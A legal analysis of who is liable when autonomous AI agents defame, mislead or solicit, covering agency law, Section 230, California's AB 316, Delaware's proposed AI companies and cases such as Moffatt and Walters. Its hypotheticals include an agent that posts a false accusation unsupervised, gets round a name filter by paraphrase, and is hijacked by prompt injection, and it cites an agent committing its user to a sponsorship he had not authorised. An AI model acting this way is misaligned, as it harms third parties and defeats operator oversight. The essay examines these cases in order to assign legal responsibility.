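# Legal liability for what autonomous AI agents say, promote and solicit

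## What does it mean for an AI agent to speak in public, and who stands behind it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as posting or emailing, without a person approving each one. When an agent's output defames someone, misleads an investor or breaks the rules on asking strangers for money, the legal question is which person or organisation is liable. Courts will probably not treat the agent as a legal person, and as the law firm FKKS points out, it cannot pay damages or appear in court. Liability would therefore fall on the people or companies involved with the agent, but US law has not settled which of them is responsible.

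*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Of these, 24 had come out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. To count as an agent, a product had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a broad objective such as "make money" by splitting it into smaller goals, and cope with vague instructions. It also had to change things in the world through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only converses.

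### From a goal to a published statement

In a hypothetical case, Mara writes a free budgeting app in her spare time and sets up an agent with a one-line instruction, "promote my project". Nine days later, while she is asleep, a post appears on a social network from an account in the app's name. It falsely states that a reviewer who criticised the app takes money from a competitor.

Mara chose the goal and its wording. She also chose how much freedom to give the agent, because she could have asked to see every draft but did not.

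A company that Mara has never dealt with in person trained the AI model. The company's training choices shape what the model adds when an instruction gives as little detail as hers, and what it will refuse to write. Nobody at the company has heard of the app or the reviewer.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a piece of software called a framework runs it in a loop. *Agent loop*, from the documentation for the OpenClaw framework, describes how the software takes in a message, assembles the context (standing instructions, files, earlier conversation), sends it to the model, carries out the tool calls the model returns, and saves the record. The message that starts the cycle need not come from a person. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a timer that starts a full turn every 30 minutes by default, with a standing prompt to read and follow a checklist.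 The person running the agent can edit the checklist, restrict the timer's hours and choose where any resulting message goes.

The framework's author also made choices, some of them cautious. By default, a heartbeat's own message is not sent to any outside channel. But a heartbeat is a full turn, so this default presumably does little to restrain an agent that has a separate tool for posting. The framework also lets its user install a check that can block a tool call or cancel an outgoing message, but Mara did not install one.

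She did hand over the login to the app's social media account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes an agent's authority in such an account as derivative, meaning that the agent acts for the account holder, within the limits of what the account holder permitted. The service that hosts the account may still object. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's agent Comet, which shopped inside customers' Amazon accounts. According to FKKS, the court reasoned that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case is on appeal.

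At three in the morning, the timer goes off and the framework feeds the model the checklist and a search result containing the bad review. The model returns a plan to respond to criticism, then the text of a post, then the tool call that publishes it. No human chose the reviewer as a subject, the accusation or the hour. The social network then carries the post, and its ranking software may show it to thousands of people. The network's staff had already decided whether to allow automated accounts, how to rank posts and how to handle complaints.

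Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the same sequence as a timeline. The user gives an instruction at time t₀, the agent splits it into subgoals at t₁, and from t₂ to tₙ it runs tools, evaluates the results and sometimes revises the subgoals. At any of those points, the agent's actions can depart from what the user meant, what the developer anticipated, or both. Yao cites a March 2026 *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the outreach but not the sponsorship, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

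### The roles, and how they merge

Mara is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an AI agent running and gives it goals, accounts and tools. The developer trains and supplies the model. The framework author writes the software that runs the model in a loop, and the platform is the service that displays or carries the words. A user is someone who exchanges messages with an AI system, so Mara is also the user of her own agent. The reviewer is neither operator nor user, and has no relationship with any of these parties.

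Other sources divide these roles differently. The EU's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", which correspond roughly to developer and operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user, and it uses "operator" for the user who directs the agent most closely. Mara would be an "observer", the role at the opposite end of that scale.

One company can hold several of these roles. When an airline puts a chatbot on its own website, the airline is both the operator and the site owner, and the customer is the user. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's words as for the rest of its website (Schneier on Security, *AI and Liability*, 2026). When Google or OpenAI offers a chatbot to the public, the same firm is the developer,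 the framework author and the operator, so an injured person has one obvious defendant.

With AI agents, these roles tend to be split between different parties. Staufer and colleagues compared who controls what. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells business software, offers agents that run only on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure them by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither fully controls the other's contribution. Control can also be divided among several model providers. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes an unverified account by the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, who claimed to have rotated between models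 from several providers.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether blame for an agent's harmful action belongs with its owner, with the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer, or with the provider whose training left the model open to manipulation, but does not settle the question. On social networks built for agents, the platform is another candidate for blame. An agent there may pick up its behaviour from thousands of others, in which case no single person's choices explain what it did. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform that does not moderate this traffic has made a decision about safety, which courts can judge like any other.

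### The legal ideas

A single message can lead to both a civil claim and regulatory action. A civil claim is a lawsuit by the person harmed, usually for money. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly produced, and a Delaware judge let the case go forward on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Regulatory action comes from a public authority, which can seek penalties or an order to stop and usually doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT lacks meaningful safeguards.

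Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and so causing harm that a careful person would have foreseen. For agents, FKKS expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and reacted when something went wrong. Foreseeability is difficult to apply because, as Yao observes, a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that foreseeing the general class of failure is enough. Yao grants that this can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how a court should divide the blame. The scholars' reply looks sound in Mara's case, because an unsupervised agent told to promote something might well disparage a critic. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework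 at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, without any fault of one's own. The standard case is an employer who pays for what an employee did at work. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggested that the doctrine might supply precedents for AI agents. But the doctrine presupposes that another person did the wrong, and a program is not a person. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a partial exception, a new legal structure called the AIC, which Claims Journal says would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously.

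Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone can owe damages however careful it was. Plaintiffs may argue that an agent without guardrails, or without human approval for high-stakes actions, has a defective design. But product law developed around physical goods, and FKKS expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible, which would make the manufacturer's care relevant again. According to *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), a defamation plaintiff in Canada also need not show that the defendant was careless or meant any harm.

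Immunity protects a defendant even where the claim would otherwise succeed. The main immunity for online speech is Section 230, a US law passed in 1996. Before then, Schneier on Security explains, the law basically distinguished carriers such as phone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, from publishers such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service, or its user, as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The social network in Mara's case received the post from outside. It is much less clear whether Mara or the developer could claim that somebody else provided text that no human wrote.

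Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute contains no rule for dividing liability between the developer and the operator.

### Three kinds of speech

In its nine days, Mara's agent might instead have announced that a crypto token tied to the app was about to rise in value, or emailed strangers to ask for donations. Different laws govern each of these acts because each puts something different at risk.

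When a statement damages a person's reputation, the usual remedy is for that person to sue for defamation. The case depends on what the words meant, whether they were false and whether anyone else received them. The law can also require proof of what the speaker knew.

Regulators take a direct interest in talk about investments because it puts other people's savings and the honesty of markets at risk. The speaker's position matters as much as the words, so even an accurate recommendation can be unlawful if the issuer secretly paid for it.

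Requests for money or business raise the further problem of intrusion. Solicitation rules largely govern how a request is made, such as whether the recipient consented to the call, whether the sender gave a true identity, and whether a fundraiser had to register first. A message can therefore be illegal even if every word of it is true. Agents in AI Village, a public experiment with open-ended goals, have already emailed strangers on their own initiative. A single post can also fall into more than one category, for example by accusing a rival in order to sell a token.

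### Answering a question and starting a conversation

Most decisions so far concern systems that responded to a user. Air Canada's chatbot replied to a customer. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for AI summaries shown in response to a search. Starbuck's suit also concerns a chatbot. It has only survived an early attempt to dismiss it, and the judge said its first stages depend on ordinary defamation precedents.

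Part of the explanation is that chatbots reached the public first and lawsuits take years. Chatbot cases are also easier to bring, because the company is known and can pay, and the user can keep a copy of the answer. An agent's operator may be anonymous, or may be a hobbyist who can't pay damages. After AI models from OpenAI carried out cyberattacks in 2026, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026) called responsibility for an AI acting on its own an untested legal question. The article was about hacking, but there is no body of decided cases on agents' speech either.

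The most obvious change is that a person no longer has to approve what an AI says before it goes out. Yao notes that someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email still decides whether to send it. Staufer and colleagues similarly observe that chatbots often do harm when people act on their output, while agents can do it directly. They found agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved during the task, and four products that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. In 2021, Stanford HAI posed a thought experiment about a device that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts vicious lies about the coworker on Twitter. Ordinary software now has the capabilities this would require.

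An agent's post can also reach a wider audience than a chatbot's answer. A false chatbot answer may reach only the person who asked, and if that person is also its subject, it has not been published in the legal sense. An agent's post can go to the public at once, including people who did not choose to consult an AI system and may not know that one wrote the post. For 21 of the 30 agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI. A company may argue that its chatbot's users know to double-check the answers, but the German court rejected that argument even for people using Google's search, and a company would have trouble applying it to people who never used its system.

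An agent's freedom to choose what to talk about and when can both hurt and help its operator's defense. Reingold and colleagues argue that the more discretion an operator gives an agent, the harder it is for the operator to claim a passive role. That seems right about participation, since Mara supplied the goal and the account and then left the agent alone. But where a claim requires that someone knew the words were false, her absence helps her, because neither she nor anyone else had read the post.

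## Does agency law make the operator responsible for what an AI agent says?

To win against Mara, the reviewer needs a rule that treats the agent's words as Mara's or makes her liable for them anyway. Agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, usually does make the operator responsible. The reasoning is unusual, though, because US agency law does not count an AI agent as an agent.

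### Why software is not a legal agent

Lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made rules published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, and courts can depart from it. Under § 1.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person shows that they agree to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents.

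Mara's AI agent fits much of this. She wanted it to act for her, and she could change its instructions or shut it down. But an agent must also be a "person", which § 1.04 defines as an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. A program can do neither, so the comments to § 1.04 class programs, "at present", as instrumentalities (tools) of the people who use them. According to the American Law Institute's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), its members and council approve the comments as well as the rules, so this is the institute's official position and not just the drafter's opinion.

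The drafter, Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, compared an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as when any other instrument fails. She added that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for going off on private business, which relieves the employer of liability.

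DeMott had in mind programs that made transactions within fixed limits, and the words "at present" leave courts room to reconsider. Some scholars want them to, arguing that if capable programs counted as legal agents, the settled rules about authority would protect both the user and the people the program deals with. Others think treating programs as tools already solves the practical problems, and that no program now in use is independent enough to need more.

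### The rules for human representatives

A court might still borrow from the rules for human agents by analogy. Those rules differ a good deal in which facts about the principal matter.

A principal is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as defamation) that a legal agent commits with actual authority. Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. The instruction "Promote my project" probably authorises a reply to a critic, but it's hard to read it as authorising a false story about secret payments.

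Apparent authority requires outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act for the principal, and that belief must be traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, warns that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. An AI agent therefore can't establish apparent authority just by introducing itself as a company's spokesman.

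A principal must do more than show a connection with someone to be bound by what they do. DeMott describes a case in which a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express ordered railcars for scrap and paid with a cheque that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because the court held that giving someone an email address shows a connection but not authority to buy railcars. An account in an app's own name is better evidence of authority, because the account exists to make public statements for the app. Private limits on the agent would not help Mara much. In a 1917 case, Thomas Edison's record company had authorised its representative to hire singers only on unusual payment terms, but he hired them on normal ones. The company was bound because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction.

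The most important rule for wrongful speech is § 7.08. It makes a principal vicariously liable for a tort that a legal agent commits while dealing or communicating with someone on the principal's apparent behalf, if the agent's apparent authority makes the tort possible or conceals it. The comments name defamation and misrepresentation among the torts covered. The legal agent need not be an employee or have meant to benefit the principal. Courts draw on the same agency rules in telemarketing cases when a seller hires an outside firm to make its calls.

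A principal can also ratify an act, which means approving it afterwards (§ 4.01). If Mara learns what happened and shares the post with an approving comment, she is in the same position as if she had authorised it. A delay in deleting it is weaker evidence of approval, but it gets stronger the longer she leaves the post up.

Employers have the broadest liability. Under § 7.07, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. "Employee" covers anyone, paid or not, if the principal has the right to control the manner and means of their work. An act can still be within the scope of employment if the employee disobeyed an instruction. It falls outside only when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

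All these rules make the principal liable for someone else's act, but § 7.05 makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. This rule is probably the easiest to apply to software, because ordinary negligence law already covers people who use dangerous tools carelessly. Mara let the agent post without showing her its drafts, and she never installed the check that could have stopped an outgoing message.

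### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose, though, that Mara had told the agent never to write about individuals, installed a filter that blocked posts containing people's names, and tested the setup for a week. The agent then posted the accusation anyway, and got past the filter by describing the reviewer as "the woman behind the biggest budgeting blog".

If the agent is a tool, questions of authority and scope don't arise, because software has no job to step outside. The post is something Mara did with an instrument, but she doesn't automatically owe damages for it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not automatically liable for the crash, and it usually matters whether the driver neglected the car. If courts reason the same way about speech, the reviewer still has to prove that Mara personally had whatever fault the tort requires, and her filter and week of testing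 would help her defense.

If the agent is treated like an employee, Mara's precautions don't affect vicarious liability. A human marketer who ignored the rule about individuals to sell the app would still have been doing the job, so the employer would be liable. The reviewer has a different difficulty here, because § 7.07 applies only if the employee committed a tort. Where the tort requires carelessness, the court has to decide what carelessness means for a program. It might ask whether a human marketer with the same search results would have been careless to publish the accusation. Under that test Mara probably loses, even though she did about as much as anyone could expect of a hobbyist.

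The case would be different if a stranger had planted instructions on a web page that the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent had spent the night accusing the stranger's former business partner of theft. Under the employee analogy, this would look like a frolic because the accusations served no purpose of Mara's. She would have a good defence to vicarious liability under § 7.07, although the victim could still try a claim under § 7.08 because the accusations came from the app's account. The tool analysis has no concept of a frolic, so the court would ask whether Mara was careless in letting an agent read untrusted pages and publish without review.

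So the employee analogy is harsher on a careful operator whose agent is overzealous, while the tool analysis is harsher on a careless operator whose agent someone has hijacked. Plaintiffs will be tempted to combine the tool analysis for attribution with the employee analogy for fault, and operators will be tempted to do the reverse. Neither mixture seems fair, since each separates the strict half of a set of rules from the limit that normally comes with it.

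### Contracts made by software

Legislatures dealt with automated contracts long before current AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Under § 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

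The man whose agent agreed overnight to sponsor an event in Davos therefore can't escape the deal merely because he was asleep. He can still dispute whether the agreement is legally his, a question § 14 leaves open. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only where the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

DeMott notes that the official commentary to the uniform act describes an electronic agent as a machine and its user's tool. The commentary adds that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

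None of this determines who is liable for a defamatory post. The uniform act covers transactions, meaning dealings between parties in business, commerce or government, and the reviewer never dealt with Mara. Contract law also generally holds people to what the other side could reasonably understand them to have agreed, so a court can enforce a bargain without deciding whether anyone was careless. In defamation or fraud cases, the main dispute is often what the speaker knew or should have known.

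### The Air Canada chatbot

Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024, falls in between, because a misleading statement led to a purchase. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused.

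Air Canada may never have explicitly argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, although the decision is famous for that argument. In the passage reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member concluded that the airline was, "in effect", calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was simply part of the website.

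That made the words Air Canada's, and the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had given no good reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. This is the tool analysis with an added fault requirement, so an airline that had taken reasonable care might have had an argument.

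The case deserves less weight than its fame suggests. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts even in that province. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, add that the ruling does not bind courts in the United States and that the case was a straightforward dispute about misleading a consumer. The chatbot answered a customer's question on a page the airline had built for that purpose, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether an operator is liable when software picks its own subject and publishes to strangers.

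### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's legislators had Moffatt in front of them when they considered *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now § 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The law bars people and companies that made, altered or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The rest of the section limits that rule. A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of others' comparative fault. The section creates no new claim, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing one.

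TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that an earlier version of the bill would impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed. It wrote that the bill only eliminated a theoretical defence that no one seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway. The final text expressly preserves arguments about foreseeability. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, credits Senate amendments with ending the opposition. The letter compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog. It says the aim is only that makers and users of AI be "equally responsible or not responsible" compared with those of any other machine.

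In a California court, Mara could not defend herself against the reviewer by arguing that the agent acted on its own. She could argue that no reasonable person in her position would have foreseen such an accusation. Both arguments can rest on the same evidence, since the agent's independent choice of a post may be what shows that the post was unforeseeable. Judges will have to distinguish evidence of what a careful operator would have expected, which the statute allows, from the argument that the agent's independence is itself an excuse.

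The committee also wondered whether owners of rogue AI would claim that it acted *ultra vires*, outside the scope of its duties. The enacted text does not mention this claim. If the claim rests only on the software having chosen the act, it looks like the forbidden defence. But if the reviewer relies on the employee analogy, the reviewer has to prove that the AI acted within the scope of employment. Mara could then reasonably reply that she is contesting part of the reviewer's case, not raising a defence.

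### Should the law treat AI agents as representatives anyway?

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for a simpler rule, under which the law would treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They note that a company is already liable when writers it hired make mistakes in its summaries, and is bound when a human agent signs contracts in its name. Similarly, a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If using AI removed that liability, they argue, companies would have a reason to replace people with software. They acknowledge that full liability could make some AI lawyers, doctors and media influencers unprofitable, and they find that acceptable.

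The point about incentives is strong, and it doesn't depend on whether software is a legal person. But the comparisons rest on different rules. The writers' employer is liable under the rules on employment, the company is bound by the contract under the rules on authority, and the doctor is liable for the doctor's own negligence. An operator could accept all three and still ask which rule governs an unsupervised post, and whether taking care is a defence.

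A more basic objection is that the usual justifications for holding a principal liable, control and foreseeability, may be missing. In an example DeMott gives, a website's sponsor had contributed $8,000 to the site's operator but was not vicariously liable for a defamatory message posted there, because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published. Mara can choose her agent's goal and shut the agent down, but how it turns that goal into sentences depends heavily on training by a company she can't direct. She also can't predict which falsehood it will produce. Lee and colleagues likewise regard foreseeability and the division of responsibility among developers, operators and others as contested.

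This objection seems weaker against operators than it first appears. Agency law requires a right to control, and an operator who could have insisted on approving every post had that right, even if she never used it. Employers can't predict every false statement an employee will make either. The objection is stronger where the operator couldn't have done better, as with the careful version of Mara, and where the falsehood came from a defect that only the developer could have found.

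Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose work Lee and colleagues describe, try to avoid the dispute over legal status. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They could likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it without making the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay would have courts consider how far the system exceeded its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. These factors offer a way to discuss a program's "intent" without deciding whether it has a mind, but no court has to apply them, and they don't settle which of several defendants should pay.

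### Delaware's proposed AI companies

Nay is also the chief executive of Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems. In July 2026, he and Delaware's Secretary of State announced a more radical approach. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in which an AI agent would run daily affairs. The company could own property and be sued in its own name. It would have a single owner, called the member, and would operate only inside a supervised test programme that ends after 30 months. Gervais and Nay had called personhood for AI "a blunt instrument". The two positions are only just compatible, because the legal person in Delaware would be the company and not the software.

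The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would reverse the Restatement's rule for these companies by making the AI manager a legal agent and the company its principal. To supply the state of mind that software lacks, the bill would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intends its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. It is uncertain whether a court would apply those presumptions in a defamation suit.

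The draft rules out both arguments that Mara's reviewer might use against the owner, or "member", as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member is not liable solely because the AIC was its "instrumentality", or under agency law. This protection does not apply if the member used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Wilful" here includes violations that the person should have recognised. The member also stays liable for its own conduct under other law.

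Applicants must be Delaware entities, so Mara could not apply as an individual, but she could form a company to apply. The reviewer would then have a definite defendant, with at least the minimum capital that the Secretary of State sets. That might be better than suing an anonymous or penniless operator, but it would be worse than suing a rich one, because damages beyond the AIC's assets would be hard to collect. The draft mainly protects counterparties, the people who do business with the AIC, who must receive a warning about the liability shield before any dealings. A person whom the AIC defames gets no such warning and never chose to take the risk, although applicants must describe the risks to outsiders.

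Supporters disagree about how to describe the shield. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as saying, "We're not trying to shield liability", and reports her view that the aim is to define where liability falls. But John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the incentive to join would be the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. His account matches the bill's text better. Law professor David Hoffman has voiced concern about "outsourcing liability", and another law professor, Christopher Bruner, told WHYY that there was no overarching plan for what happens if such companies cause harm.

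By late October, a congressional oversight committee was also questioning the project (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026), and state lawmakers are not expected to consider it before January 2027.

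## How does US defamation law treat a false statement that no human wrote?

Even if a court treats the post about the reviewer as Mara's own act, the reviewer still has to prove every element of defamation. Most concern the words and the people who read them, so they apply to a machine-written sentence with little change. Fault is harder to apply because it depends on what somebody knew or should have known when the statement was published, and nobody had read the post by then.

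US courts have so far decided little about false statements that no human wrote. Law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine US suits over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Only Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia case, seems to have reached a decision based on evidence.

### The words and the reader

States phrase the test for defamation differently. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) says that Delaware requires a defamatory statement that refers to the plaintiff, a third party who received it and understood it as defamatory, and an injury to the plaintiff. Tennessee's test includes fault, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false and defamatory, recklessly disregarded the truth, or negligently failed to find it out. In every state, the First Amendment also requires a public figure to prove actual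 malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual civil one.

The statement has to be one of fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic", meaning that the model picks each word according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. This isn't convincing as a general rule. Defamation depends on how a reader would understand the words, and someone who reads that a reviewer takes money from a competitor can't see how the sentence was produced. In the activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google, the company assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide the point.

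Falsity is easy to prove when a model invents an accusation outright, but harder when it overstates a real document. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI output stating that a federal court had found he committed securities fraud. The court had found only that he sold crypto tokens without registering the offering. The Securities and Exchange Commission did accuse him of fraud, but he settled without admitting or denying it. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that newspapers often face similar claims.

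A model can also attach a true statement to the wrong person. In Battle v. Microsoft, the plaintiff alleged that AI output had merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names. If readers would reasonably take the result to be about the plaintiff, the fact that the words are true of someone else doesn't help the defendant.

Publication is harder to prove in chatbot cases than it would be in the case of Mara's reviewer, because the plaintiff in a chatbot case has to find somebody else who received the falsehood. Adams cites a federal appeals court's view that the law presumes somebody read an article printed in a general-circulation periodical. A court could extend that presumption to a post on a busy social network, though the argument would be weaker for an account with no followers.

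The rules on harm do not depend on who wrote the words. Delaware does not require the plaintiff to prove specific financial losses for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee never presumes damages, but a plaintiff there can show humiliation or emotional distress instead of lost income.

### Whose fault, and at what moment?

A reporter who writes a false sentence has some state of mind about it, and a court can look for evidence of that in notes, emails and testimony. When a model generates a false sentence, several people have made choices at different times that led to it.

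When the developer's staff release the model, they know it will produce some false statements about real people, but not which ones. When Mara started her agent, she knew that her app had critics and that the agent might write about them, but she did not know it would accuse one of taking money.

Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that actual malice means knowledge or recklessness on the part of the company, not the AI. When a model generates a statement, no human has a state of mind about it until someone reads the victim's complaint.

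Negligence can apply to the earlier moments, because people can be careless about a whole class of errors. Actual malice is much harder to apply, because it concerns the truth of a specific statement. Someone can know that a model sometimes generates false statements without knowing that a particular accusation is false.

Suing a company raises a further problem because, under a rule that Adams applies, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. It isn't enough that someone else at the company knew the truth. In an AI company, the lawyer who reads a complaint may know that a statement is false but be unable to change the model, while the engineers who could change it may never have seen the complaint. Adams acknowledged that there is little case law on how the rule works for AI, and called building and managing such a tool "certainly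 a team effort".

### A reader who did not believe the output

The facts of Walters v. OpenAI were unusually favorable to the developer. In May 2023, journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked for a summary. The summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Riehl found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up.

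The Georgia court refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment for OpenAI, ruling in its favor without a trial.

Her first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it to state "actual facts" without checking. According to a court filing by OpenAI, its website carried a general warning below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, according to an account of the ruling by AEI, a think tank. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb,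 likewise attributes the result to the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output.

Walters had argued that disclaimers should count for less. He called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway, in a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). This is a good objection to a general disclaimer, because a gossip who says "I may be wrong" can still ruin someone's reputation. It is weaker against the specific warnings Riehl saw, which gave him reason to distrust that particular summary.

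Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would make things up. She replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer could then be liable for any mistaken output no matter how much care it took. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short, but he offered no evidence of either.

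Cason also found no actual malice. She classified Walters as a public figure, partly because of his audience, which he estimated at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his show. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters did not rebut this. He also did not show that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false.

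Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. Georgia law allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff has requested a retraction, and he never had. Because the statement involved a matter of public concern, the court could presume damages only if he proved actual malice.

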